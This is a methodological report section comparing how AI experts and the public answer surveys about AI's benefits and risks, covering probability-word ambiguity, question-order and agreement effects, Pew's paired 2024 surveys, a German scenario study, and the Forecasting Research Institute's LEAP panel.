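Surveys that ask for probabilities often get too many answers of exactly 50%. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argue that many of these answers aren't probabilities. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea", and people who feel that way write down 50%.

Respondents who answer 50% to mean "I don't know" affect the mean more than the median. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and the other ten write 50% because they don't know. The mean is 9.5%, while the median is still 5%. If a larger share of the public than of experts answers this way, the public's mean will be higher even if everyone with an opinion says 5%.

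Experts may also choose a middle answer when they have no view. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI asked how likely it is that a common argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid feedback loop of AI-driven progress, is broadly correct. The median answer each time was "about even chance". Some respondents surely considered the arguments evenly balanced, but others may have picked the middle because they were unsure. A follow-up question could separate the two groups by asking whether respondents meant that both outcomes are equally likely or that they didn't know.

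Verbal answers avoid false precision, but people attach very different numbers to the same words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

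The word "likely" has the same problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines it as a probability of at least 66%, but pollsters rarely define it for their respondents. Research cited in *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people call a typical outcome likely even when its probability is low. This may help explain why so many Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

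Budescu and colleagues tested statements from IPCC reports in 24 countries and found that readers came closer to the intended meaning of probability words when the numerical range was printed beside them. ESPAI prints 60–90% beside "likely" on some items, but none of the public polls on extinction described above printed numbers beside the words.

### Middle options, agreement and question order

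*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) reports the classic experiments on opinion questions, a long series of split-ballot experiments in American national surveys. The results are directly relevant to the polls in this report.

Offering a *middle option* always drew more people to the middle, usually by about 10 to 20 points. These people tended to come from both sides in proportion, so the balance between the two opposing answers hardly changed. This casts doubt on the idea that Pew's and Quinnipiac's results on general attitudes differ because only Pew offered a middle option. If the people who chose that option in 2026 had split in the same proportion as everyone else, about 84% of Pew's respondents would have been negative, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's poll. The two questions were also about different things, which probably matters more.

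Leaving out a "don't know" option produces opinions that people may not have. Schuman and Presser asked about a farm trade bill that almost nobody could have followed. About three in ten people gave an opinion when interviewers didn't offer "don't know", compared with about one in ten when they did. Questions about AI legislation or "autonomous agents" may get some such answers, and more from the public than from researchers.

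*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In one of the experiments, 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, while 57% of another random group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. At least 17% of people must therefore have been willing to agree with either statement. The AI Policy Institute's 84% and Field's 78% come from items that asked for agreement, and neither item has a reversed version to check the result against.

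*Question order* can have an even larger effect. In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries work there, and 37% said yes. When the question came after one about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. People who had just claimed a right for their own side felt they ought to grant it to the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%, so the effect had shrunk from 36 points to 20.

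Experiments suggest that context also affects answers about AI risk. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read different news headlines before asking about AI's risks. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks, but people remained at least as worried about immediate harms. Opening a poll with questions about human survival could similarly affect later answers.

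AI Impacts asked all ESPAI respondents for the chance of extremely bad outcomes, but only a random half rated other AI risks first. Comparing the two halves would show whether thinking about other dangers first changes experts' estimates. The analysis would need no new survey, because AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced an open-source codebase for working with the data.

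### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge the effect of wording without random assignment. The study surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated the discussion.

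They adapted the general version of ESPAI's extinction question. Among the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event, the mean beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI 2023. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. But a great deal differed besides the wording:

- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".
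- Respondents chose one of seven ranges, each with a verbal label, whereas ESPAI's respondents wrote a number.
- The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, and most weren't academics, let alone AI researchers.
- They answered in March 2026, more than two years after ESPAI, on their phones at the event.

Kestin and Soares list most of these differences and don't claim to separate the effects. The numbers they report are enough to narrow down a few of those effects.

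The mean uses the midpoint of each range, which can distort individual answers. Someone who would have written 5% in ESPAI counts as 12.5%, the midpoint of the 5–20% range. But no range is wider than 20 points, so no answer can be off by more than 10. Even if everyone's real estimate was at the bottom of their range, the mean would still be above 40%, so the rounding can't account for the gap.

The ranges could also have influenced which answer people chose. Schwarz and colleagues showed this effect in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched. When "more than two and a half hours" was the highest option, 16% reported watching that much. When the list split that top range into several options, 38% did. People seem to assume that the middle of a scale represents the average person. At Harvard, the middle option was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and only two of the seven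 ranges lay below 20%. Both the position of the middle option and the everyday meaning of "fifty-fifty" gave unsure respondents a reason to choose it.

Self-selection was probably at least as important. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using a published statement that other pollsters had used word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates differ here too, but such large gaps on the same statement suggest that this audience was already far more alarmed than most groups.

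The event itself had a smaller effect. An hour of argument and questions raised the mean probability from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The study had no comparison group that skipped the talk, so some of the increase may reflect pressure to agree with the speaker. Giving half the audience the question without the "unimpeded" clause would have isolated the effect of that clause.

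### Are the effects the same size in both groups?

Researchers could correct for a change of wording if it moved experts and the public by the same amount.

Wording and format affect experts' answers too. ESPAI's respondents are highly trained in mathematics, yet a change of format moved their forecast by 17 years. The readers who disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant were professional analysts who had approved the phrase themselves.

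There are still reasons to expect larger effects among the public than among experts. In 1996, Narayan and Krosnick reanalysed Schuman and Presser's experiments and found that several effects, including agreement bias, were stronger among people with less education. People without a settled view also need more hints from the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might protect researchers from an effect like the one FRI found. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, so a list of rare events would be unlikely to lower their estimates drastically.

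That second argument is weak because people who think a lot about AI risk may have been worried to begin with. It also doesn't show how they would answer in another format. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said that FRI had not yet tried the test on experts or experienced forecasters.

Such a test would still need a definition of "the same size." Suppose the new format lowered the experts' median from 3% to 0.003% and the public's from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The experts' median would have fallen more in percentage points (about 3, compared with 2), but the public's would have fallen more as a ratio (600,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold). The ratio is more informative for very small risks. For example, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a government might act on the first risk and not the second.

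For ordinary opinion questions, sample size is the main obstacle to comparing how wording affects experts and the public. Suppose researchers test two wordings of a yes-or-no question, giving each to 500 experts and 500 members of the public, and opinion is fairly evenly divided. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the wording effect within one group, and about 9 for the difference between the two groups' effects. The survey could not reliably distinguish a wording change that moved the public by 15 points and experts by 8 from one that moved both equally.

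## Surveys that put the same attitude questions to both groups

When experts and the public answer the same question, differences in wording can't explain a gap between their answers, though the two groups may still understand the words differently. Pew's paired 2024 surveys are the largest such comparison of attitudes to AI. A German study compared the two groups on 71 possible futures, and Elon University did so on 15 topics.

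### How Pew found its experts

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* lists the 21 conferences from which Pew drew its experts. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning meeting, to trade shows and events on ethics, finance and government. After removing people who lived abroad, Pew had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

A trial mailing in August 2024 produced very few completed surveys. Pew waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to stress the topic, and offered a $25 gift card. In the end 1,013 experts completed the survey, about 12% of the list.

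That is a low response rate, but the public survey's was lower. Counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it, only 3% of the people originally approached took part. Pew could weight the public's answers to match the population, but it had no benchmark for the make-up of American AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted.

The experts surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025) were largely young academics. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% worked for a private company, and 40% were still students. Men made up 74% of the group, 79% were under 45, and 86% had a postgraduate education.

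### Which questions matched

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) prints the expert and public surveys in full. Counting each line of a list as a separate item, 58 items have the same wording and answer options in both, apart from small changes for the 4% of public respondents who answered by telephone.

Pew asked the public how often they themselves interact with AI, but asked experts how often people in the United States do. Among the public, 27% answered "several times a day" or more, compared with 79% of experts. This can't show that experts use AI more, because the experts weren't describing their own habits. Pew used the same wording in both surveys to ask how helpful chatbots have been, but asked only people who had used one, which was nearly all the experts and well under half of the public.

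The two groups also saw different material before the matched questions. The public read that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognizing speech and pictures as examples. Experts saw no definition, but they had just confirmed that their work or research relates to AI, which may have encouraged them to answer as professionals. These differences are much smaller than those between ESPAI and an opinion poll, and they are unlikely to produce gaps of 40 or 50 points.

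### Large gaps and apparent agreement

The table uses the percentages in Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025) and the full report. Each gap is the experts' figure minus the public's. The last column recalculates the gap without the people who answered "not sure", because the public chose this answer far more often than the experts did.

| Item | Experts | Public | Gap | Gap without "not sure" |
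|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% | +57 | +55 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm you | 76% | 24% | +52 | +48 |
| Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 | +47 |
| Positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 | +39 |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% | +36 | Not offered |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | −25 | −33 |
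| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | −15 | −20 |
| Negative impact on elections | 61% | 50% | +11 | +2 |
| Would like more control over AI in own life | 57% | 55% | +2 | −15 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | −2 | −7 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 | −9 |

The large gaps are about benefits, and they remain after the correction. The gap on AI's overall impact on the country stays at 39 points. Chance doesn't explain these gaps either, since even a gap of about 4 points would be unusual if the full groups agreed. Pew asked only half of each group some of the questions, such as the one on how people do their jobs, but the margin for those questions is still only about 5 points.

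The gap on personal benefit needs a different interpretation from the other gaps, because the "you" in the question refers to people in different circumstances. An expert who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose from it may both be right, and may agree completely about what AI will do.

McClain and colleagues present personal control over AI and regulation as common ground. Similar shares of the public and experts wanted more control, but much of that agreement comes from people who gave no opinion. On this question, 26% of the public were unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Only 19% of the public were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 38% of experts. Among people with a view, about 74% of the public and 59% of experts wanted more control.

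The public and experts agree more closely on regulation. Most people in each group feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI. Excluding those who were unsure widens the gap between the groups to only 7 points, with the public more in favour of regulation. The text of Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* swaps the two "not sure" figures, which the topline gives as 21% for the public and 16% for experts. Using the swapped figures to exclude the unsure would make the groups appear to agree almost exactly.

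Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on the surveys, told Communications of the ACM that experts are "consistently more positive" than the public (*What Do You Think About AI?*). That is true of most items, but experts were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62% of experts and 33% of the public) and lawyers (38% and 23%). Experts seem to expect AI to be capable, which makes them more hopeful about productivity but less hopeful about some occupations. As in the UCL team's comparison with British polls, the two groups differ more about AI's benefits than about most of its harms.

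### Old expert answers beside new public ones

Pew has continued to poll the public, but its expert figures for the same questions still date from 2024. In June 2026, 52% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of experts in 2024. Comparing these figures assumes that experts haven't changed their minds in the twenty months between the surveys.

Opinion on this item can move faster than that. The public's figure rose 14 points in about eight months, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. If expert opinion had also moved 14 points in either direction since 2024, the gap in 2026 could be anywhere from 23 to 51 points.

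### Seventy-one futures, rated in Germany

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about specific developments instead of AI in general. *AI & Society* published the final version in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The team recruited 1,354 members of the German public, removed incomplete and low-quality responses, and compared the remaining 1,100 people with 119 academic experts. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the survey took place in early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, so the results were three years old when the journal published them.

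Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it. The team left out a further rating, of risk to society, because it tracked personal risk so closely. Both groups answered the same questions, the public in German and the experts in English.

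Every rating used a six-point scale, which the team converted to run from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

| Average rating | Experts | Public | Difference | In scale steps | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 | +12.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 | −15.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
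| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The last column shows each difference divided by the typical spread of people's average ratings, calculated from the published test statistics. The largest of the four, for benefit, implies that a randomly chosen expert would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen member of the public about two times in three. That difference is real but too small to support the phrase "radically different visions" in Petrova's headline. Brauner and colleagues call the effects generally small.

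The two groups also ranked the scenarios similarly. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Both gave their lowest value rating to criminals misusing AI.

Two scenarios are close to the extinction questions that other surveys put to only one group. Respondents rated the likelihood of each on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", so the scores are not probabilities. For AI destroying humanity within ten years, experts averaged −76 and the public −20, the second-largest difference in likelihood on the list, after AI being humorous. For AI escaping human control, experts averaged −24 and the public +18. These ratings suggest that the German public took both dangers more seriously than the experts did.

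Careless answers could account for some of this. On average, members of the public rated the destruction of humanity (−43) as less bad than AI supervising their private lives (−51). It is hard to believe they meant this. Random clicking would average zero, so it would pull an extreme rating towards the middle and make an unlikely catastrophe look more likely. But it couldn't move a rating across the midpoint, as happened with the loss of control.

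### Do experts discount risk?

The study's most striking claim is that the two groups weigh risks and benefits differently. Brauner and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how a person's average value rating changes with their average ratings of risk and benefit. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results are:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

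For the public, 10 extra points of risk lower the value rating by 3.6 points, while 10 extra points of benefit raise it by 7, so risk counts about half as much as benefit. For experts, the changes are about 2 and 6.2 points, so risk counts about a third as much as benefit.

The whole gap in value comes from the public seeing more risk and less benefit than experts do, rather than from how each group weighs the two. Putting the experts' average ratings of risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a value of about 0, slightly higher than the −4 that experts actually gave. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −20, the same as the public's own result.

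The difference in weights is also less certain than it looks. With only 119 experts, the data are compatible with experts weighing benefits anywhere from roughly 1.7 to 6 times as much as risks, a range that includes the public's figure of about 2. Experts do appear to give risk alone less weight than the public does, but this depends on the analysis. When Brauner and colleagues compared each scenario's average ratings instead of each person's, the weights on risk were nearly identical, at −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public.

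### What 119 experts can support

The sample is large enough to show that the groups' overall averages differ. The 20-point gap on benefit has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Differences on single scenarios are less certain. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so an average of 25 experts and about 230 members of the public rated each one. This gives a margin of error of about 20 to 25 points for the difference between the groups on one scenario. The 56-point difference on the likelihood of AI destroying humanity is well outside that margin, but the 12-point difference on how risky this would be is within it. Rating 71 scenarios in four ways also produces 284 comparisons, and about 14 of them would appear significant by chance even if the groups agreed on everything.

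Here, too, the makeup of the expert sample is a bigger worry than sampling error. The team contacted about 450 researchers, starting with its own academic network, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Most of the 119 who took part lived in Germany, and 62 rated themselves as having "basic knowledge" or being "well-informed", not as experts. The expert sample was also younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and 78% were men, compared with 48% of the public. The comparison of averages doesn't adjust for any of this. The team published its data, so others could adjust for age and sex, although only 25 of the experts were women.

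### Elon University's 2024 comparison

An older comparison shows that results can depend a lot on which experts take part. In 2024, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future center asked a representative sample of American adults how AI would affect fifteen areas of life by 2040. It put similar questions to technology experts around the world in a canvass it calls "non-scientific".

Here experts were often more negative than the public. Among experts, 79% expected the impact on privacy to be more negative than positive, compared with 66% of the public. For wealth inequality the figures were 70% and 37%, and for politics and elections 67% and 51%. Experts were more negative on five of the seven topics that appear on both groups' published lists of top concerns. The public was more negative only about employment, by 55% to 43%, and the groups tied on relationships.

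The center asked only the experts about ten further topics, including criminal justice, transport, shopping and city life. One of these, warfare, ranked fourth among the experts' worries, with 61% expecting a negative impact. Its absence from the public's list is therefore not evidence that the public worries about it less.

Pew's surveys from the same year covered some of the same topics as Elon's, over a similar time span. The two public samples gave almost the same answers. In Elon's survey, 51% expected AI to have a negative impact on elections and 46% expected one on relationships, compared with 50% and 47% in Pew's. The expert samples differed more, with Elon's more negative than Pew's about relationships (46% against 43%), elections (67% against 61%) and criminal justice (40% against 31%). The wording was not identical, but the pattern is what one would expect if public samples are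 drawn from a defined population while expert samples depend on whom each research team invites.

### How the make-up of a sample moves the gap

Pew's results by sex make it possible to estimate how far the composition of the expert sample affects the gap. Comparing men with men and women with women gives quite different answers on some items:

| Item | Expert men | Public men | Gap | Expert women | Public women | Gap |
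|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive impact on the US | 63% | 22% | +41 | 36% | 12% | +24 |
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 15% | +38 | 30% | 7% | +23 |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 18% | +40 | 30% | 9% | +21 |
| AI is more likely to benefit you | 81% | 31% | +50 | 64% | 18% | +46 |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 35% | 52% | −17 | 45% | 63% | −18 |

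On the first three items, the gap between experts and the public is almost twice as large among men as among women. A sample of experts that is three-quarters men will therefore show a larger gap than a balanced one.

Pew found a 39-point gap between experts and the public on AI's impact on the country. If the expert sample had equal numbers of men and women, and each group answered as it did in Pew's survey, the gap would be about 32 or 33 points. It would be about 46 points if all the experts were men and 19 if all were women, so changing the balance of men and women among the experts would not eliminate the gap.

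Reweighting the public instead, so that it has the same share of men as the experts, raises the public's figure from 17% to about 20% and leaves a gap of 36 points. The two adjustments give different results because men and women differ by 27 points among experts but only 10 among the public.

Ethnicity may matter as much. Half of Pew's experts were Asian, and among the public, 31% of Asian adults expected a positive impact, compared with 15% of White adults. Giving the public the experts' ethnic mix would raise its figure to about 24%. This estimate is rough because Pew's results for Asian adults cover only English speakers. Matching the experts' ages would add only about a point. If the adjustments for sex, ethnicity and age added up, the public's figure would be about 28% and the gap would still be 28 points.

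Small gaps between experts and the public are more sensitive to who is in the expert sample. The near-agreement about companies depends on a sample dominated by academics, who trust companies much less than experts in industry do. If the shares working in universities and in private companies had been reversed, about 45% of experts would have lacked confidence in companies instead of 55%. The gap with the public would have grown from 4 points to 14, and Pew could have reported a disagreement.

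Most of the large gaps in Pew's surveys therefore reflect differences between the groups themselves rather than wording or the balance of men and women. Knowledge of AI isn't necessarily the cause, but education remains a possible one, since 86% of the experts had postgraduate education and Pew's tables for these items don't show the public's answers by education. Pew knows its panel members' education, so it could compare the experts with highly educated members of the public without a new survey.

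Income from AI is harder to separate from expertise. Among experts, 63% of those at private companies were positive about AI's impact on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. If commercial interest were the main reason for experts' optimism, the figure for academics should be much closer to the public's 17%. But academics also have grants, reputations and future jobs that depend on AI, so the comparison only limits how much of the optimism could come from working for a company.

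Pew's experts are self-selected in two ways. People who expect AI to do good are probably more likely to choose a career in it, and experts who care about the public debate may be more likely to answer Pew's invitation. A single survey can't separate the effect of studying AI from the views that led people to study it, and the same problem applies to safety specialists' high estimates of risk. To do that, researchers would have to follow students from before they enter the field and compare those who stay with those who leave.

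## Forecasting panels that include the public

Pew used the same wording for experts and the public, but each respondent had to decide what counted as a "positive impact." A forecasting question leaves less room for interpretation because it specifies a measurable outcome, a date and a *settlement rule*, which states in advance what evidence will decide the answer. If experts and the public both read the question carefully, they are forecasting the same event, whether or not they would welcome it.

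The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has put such questions to both experts and the public since June 2025, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The first three surveys drew on 339 experts, 1,400 members of the public, and 60 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

### What a settlement rule does

One LEAP question asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count under LEAP's rule because Anthropic had already released both models. In an opinion poll, people could reasonably disagree about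 whether it counted.

Settlement rules also let FRI reward accuracy. Murphy and colleagues describe payments based on proper scoring rules, which pay people the most on average when they report what they believe. Panellists spend more time on their answers than most poll respondents. The median expert took 44 minutes per survey and the median member of the public took 29, while Pew aims to keep its surveys to 10 to 15 minutes.

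Even a precise question can fail. FRI dropped one about the use of AI in school lessons because too many people had misread it.

The questions also come with background information, which can influence the answers. Before forecasting what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, panellists read that the current share was 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Both groups saw the same 2%, so it is unlikely to be the main reason their forecasts differ. It may, however, have drawn their forecasts closer together.

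Forecasts can't replace attitude questions, because people who expect the same future may feel differently about it. For example, two people could accept the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* and still disagree about whether AI's impact would be positive. The median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, but forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case.

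### An unusually engaged public

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited most of LEAP's public participants from its own earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, an online research platform. It first invited about 2,600 people who had actively taken part in projects lasting several weeks. It then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. The number of participants varies between surveys, and FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public.

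Weighting can correct the balance of ages or parties, but it can't make people who volunteer for weeks of forecasting typical of those who don't. An attitude question in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) spring 2026 survey suggests how much this may matter. FRI asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, much as Pew had in 2024. The table combines Pew's results with those in FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

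| Share expecting a positive impact | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | 56% | 17% | 39 points |
| LEAP, 2026 | 57.5% | 42% | 15.5 points |

Experts answered almost identically in the two surveys, but LEAP's public respondents were 25 points more positive than Pew's. The surveys' different dates are unlikely to explain this, since national polls show no sign that Americans warmed to AI between 2024 and 2026. Differences in the answer options could account for some of the 25 points. Much of the rest probably comes from LEAP's use of online volunteers instead of a random sample. Even on matched questions, then, the gap between experts and the public in LEAP may differ from the one a probability sample would show.

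Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain the public's forecasts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. This is some evidence against carelessness, but both groups came from the same pool of engaged participants.

Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Reducing their weight to match the invitation list did not meaningfully change the results.

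### Where the forecasts differ

The public usually expects slower change than experts do. In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' did in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The work-hours forecasts for 2030 were 18% among experts and 10% among the public, and the forecasts for self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips were 20% and 12%. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the public expected 50%.

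Later surveys show more variety. The table combines results from the spring 2026 survey with those from a late 2025 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
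| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The two questions about software tasks use the same test, but experts and the public differ by less than half an hour on the end-of-year question and by seven years on the longer forecast. Panellists knew that the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which left little room for disagreement about the end of the year. Differences in outlook have more time to add up in a longer forecast. The public expected the tiny companies a year earlier than experts did, which is an exception to the usual pattern.

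Comparing only medians makes the groups look more separate than they are. Murphy and colleagues' results imply that a randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Experts also disagree widely among themselves. When asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of them said less than 10% and another quarter said at least 50%. The public's median answer was 15%, lower than the experts' median of 25% but within the middle half of expert answers. The two groups differed more clearly in their high forecasts for FrontierMath, with 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expecting AI to score at least 90% by 2030.

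LEAP also captures individual uncertainty by collecting a low and a high forecast from each person in addition to a central one. For work hours in 2030, the median expert's low forecast was 9%, meaning they saw a one-in-four chance that the actual figure would be lower. The typical expert therefore considered the public's central forecast of 10% somewhat unlikely but quite possible.

Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, its results can also separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists predicted where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of historic technologies. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap grew slightly.

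### Harm and catastrophe

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 included direct questions about risk. In one, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The gap ran the other way in Pew's survey, where 35% of the public and 20% of experts called "major harm to humans" extremely or very likely within 20 years. Pew's 35% is a share of people and matches LEAP's 35% only by coincidence, since LEAP's figure is a probability. LEAP's settlement rule may explain the reversal. Pew's respondents could picture anything from lost jobs to mass death, whereas LEAP set a threshold much lower than most people's idea of an AI disaster. One serious failure in a power grid could reach it. LEAP's panellists most often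 mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

Anyone who expects AI to run much of the economy will also expect it to be involved in more accidents, so an expert can give this event a high probability without being pessimistic about AI. A second possible explanation is that LEAP's public sample is more positive about AI than Pew's, and a more typical sample might have given a figure above 35%.

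The same survey asked about a global catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The published highlights give no public median for this question, so they don't show whether experts and the public differ on it.

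The 5% and ESPAI's well-known median are for different outcomes, so one doesn't confirm the other. LEAP's outcome includes disasters that most of humanity survives and excludes a permanent loss of human power in which few people die. Extinction within five years would count as a LEAP catastrophe, so anyone who gives the catastrophe a 5% chance should give such extinction at most 5%, and probably less.

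Experts' estimates also depend on how fast AI advances. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will advance, which a survey can detect only if it includes questions on both.

### A forecast about other forecasters

LEAP's most serious reporting error also concerned the speed of AI progress. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

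The survey had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. A blogger who writes as titotal then explained the problem in detail and discussed it with two of the report's authors, Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is:

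0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

Her own probability is 20%, but her best answer to LEAP's question is 28%, assuming that FRI scores answers by squared error. If FRI used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the more likely of the two results. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 28% of the panel to be fooled, would also answer 28%.

FRI measured predictions of colleagues' future judgements but reported them as beliefs about AI. A footnote in the original report described the question in a third way, as the probability that panellists would choose a scenario. According to titotal, the researchers had mixed up these versions, so respondents probably had too. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

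FRI corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show how each respondent understood the question. If some gave their own probability for the scenario and others predicted the share of panellists who would choose it, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

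FRI asked panellists to predict the panel's own vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and it needed some way to settle the question. Karger also argued that predicting the group's verdict reduces the influence of a stubborn panellist who would call any future rapid. He and titotal agreed that the error did not undermine the report's main findings, since it affected only one of 18 questions. titotal suggested first asking people for their own probability of each scenario, and then asking them to predict the panel's verdict so that FRI could score the prediction.

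The scenario labels also made the results harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", but it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered even that very unlikely by 2030. Someone who agreed with Bouchard would still have had to treat "slow" as the best match, so the 28% doesn't measure how many experts expected AI to stall.

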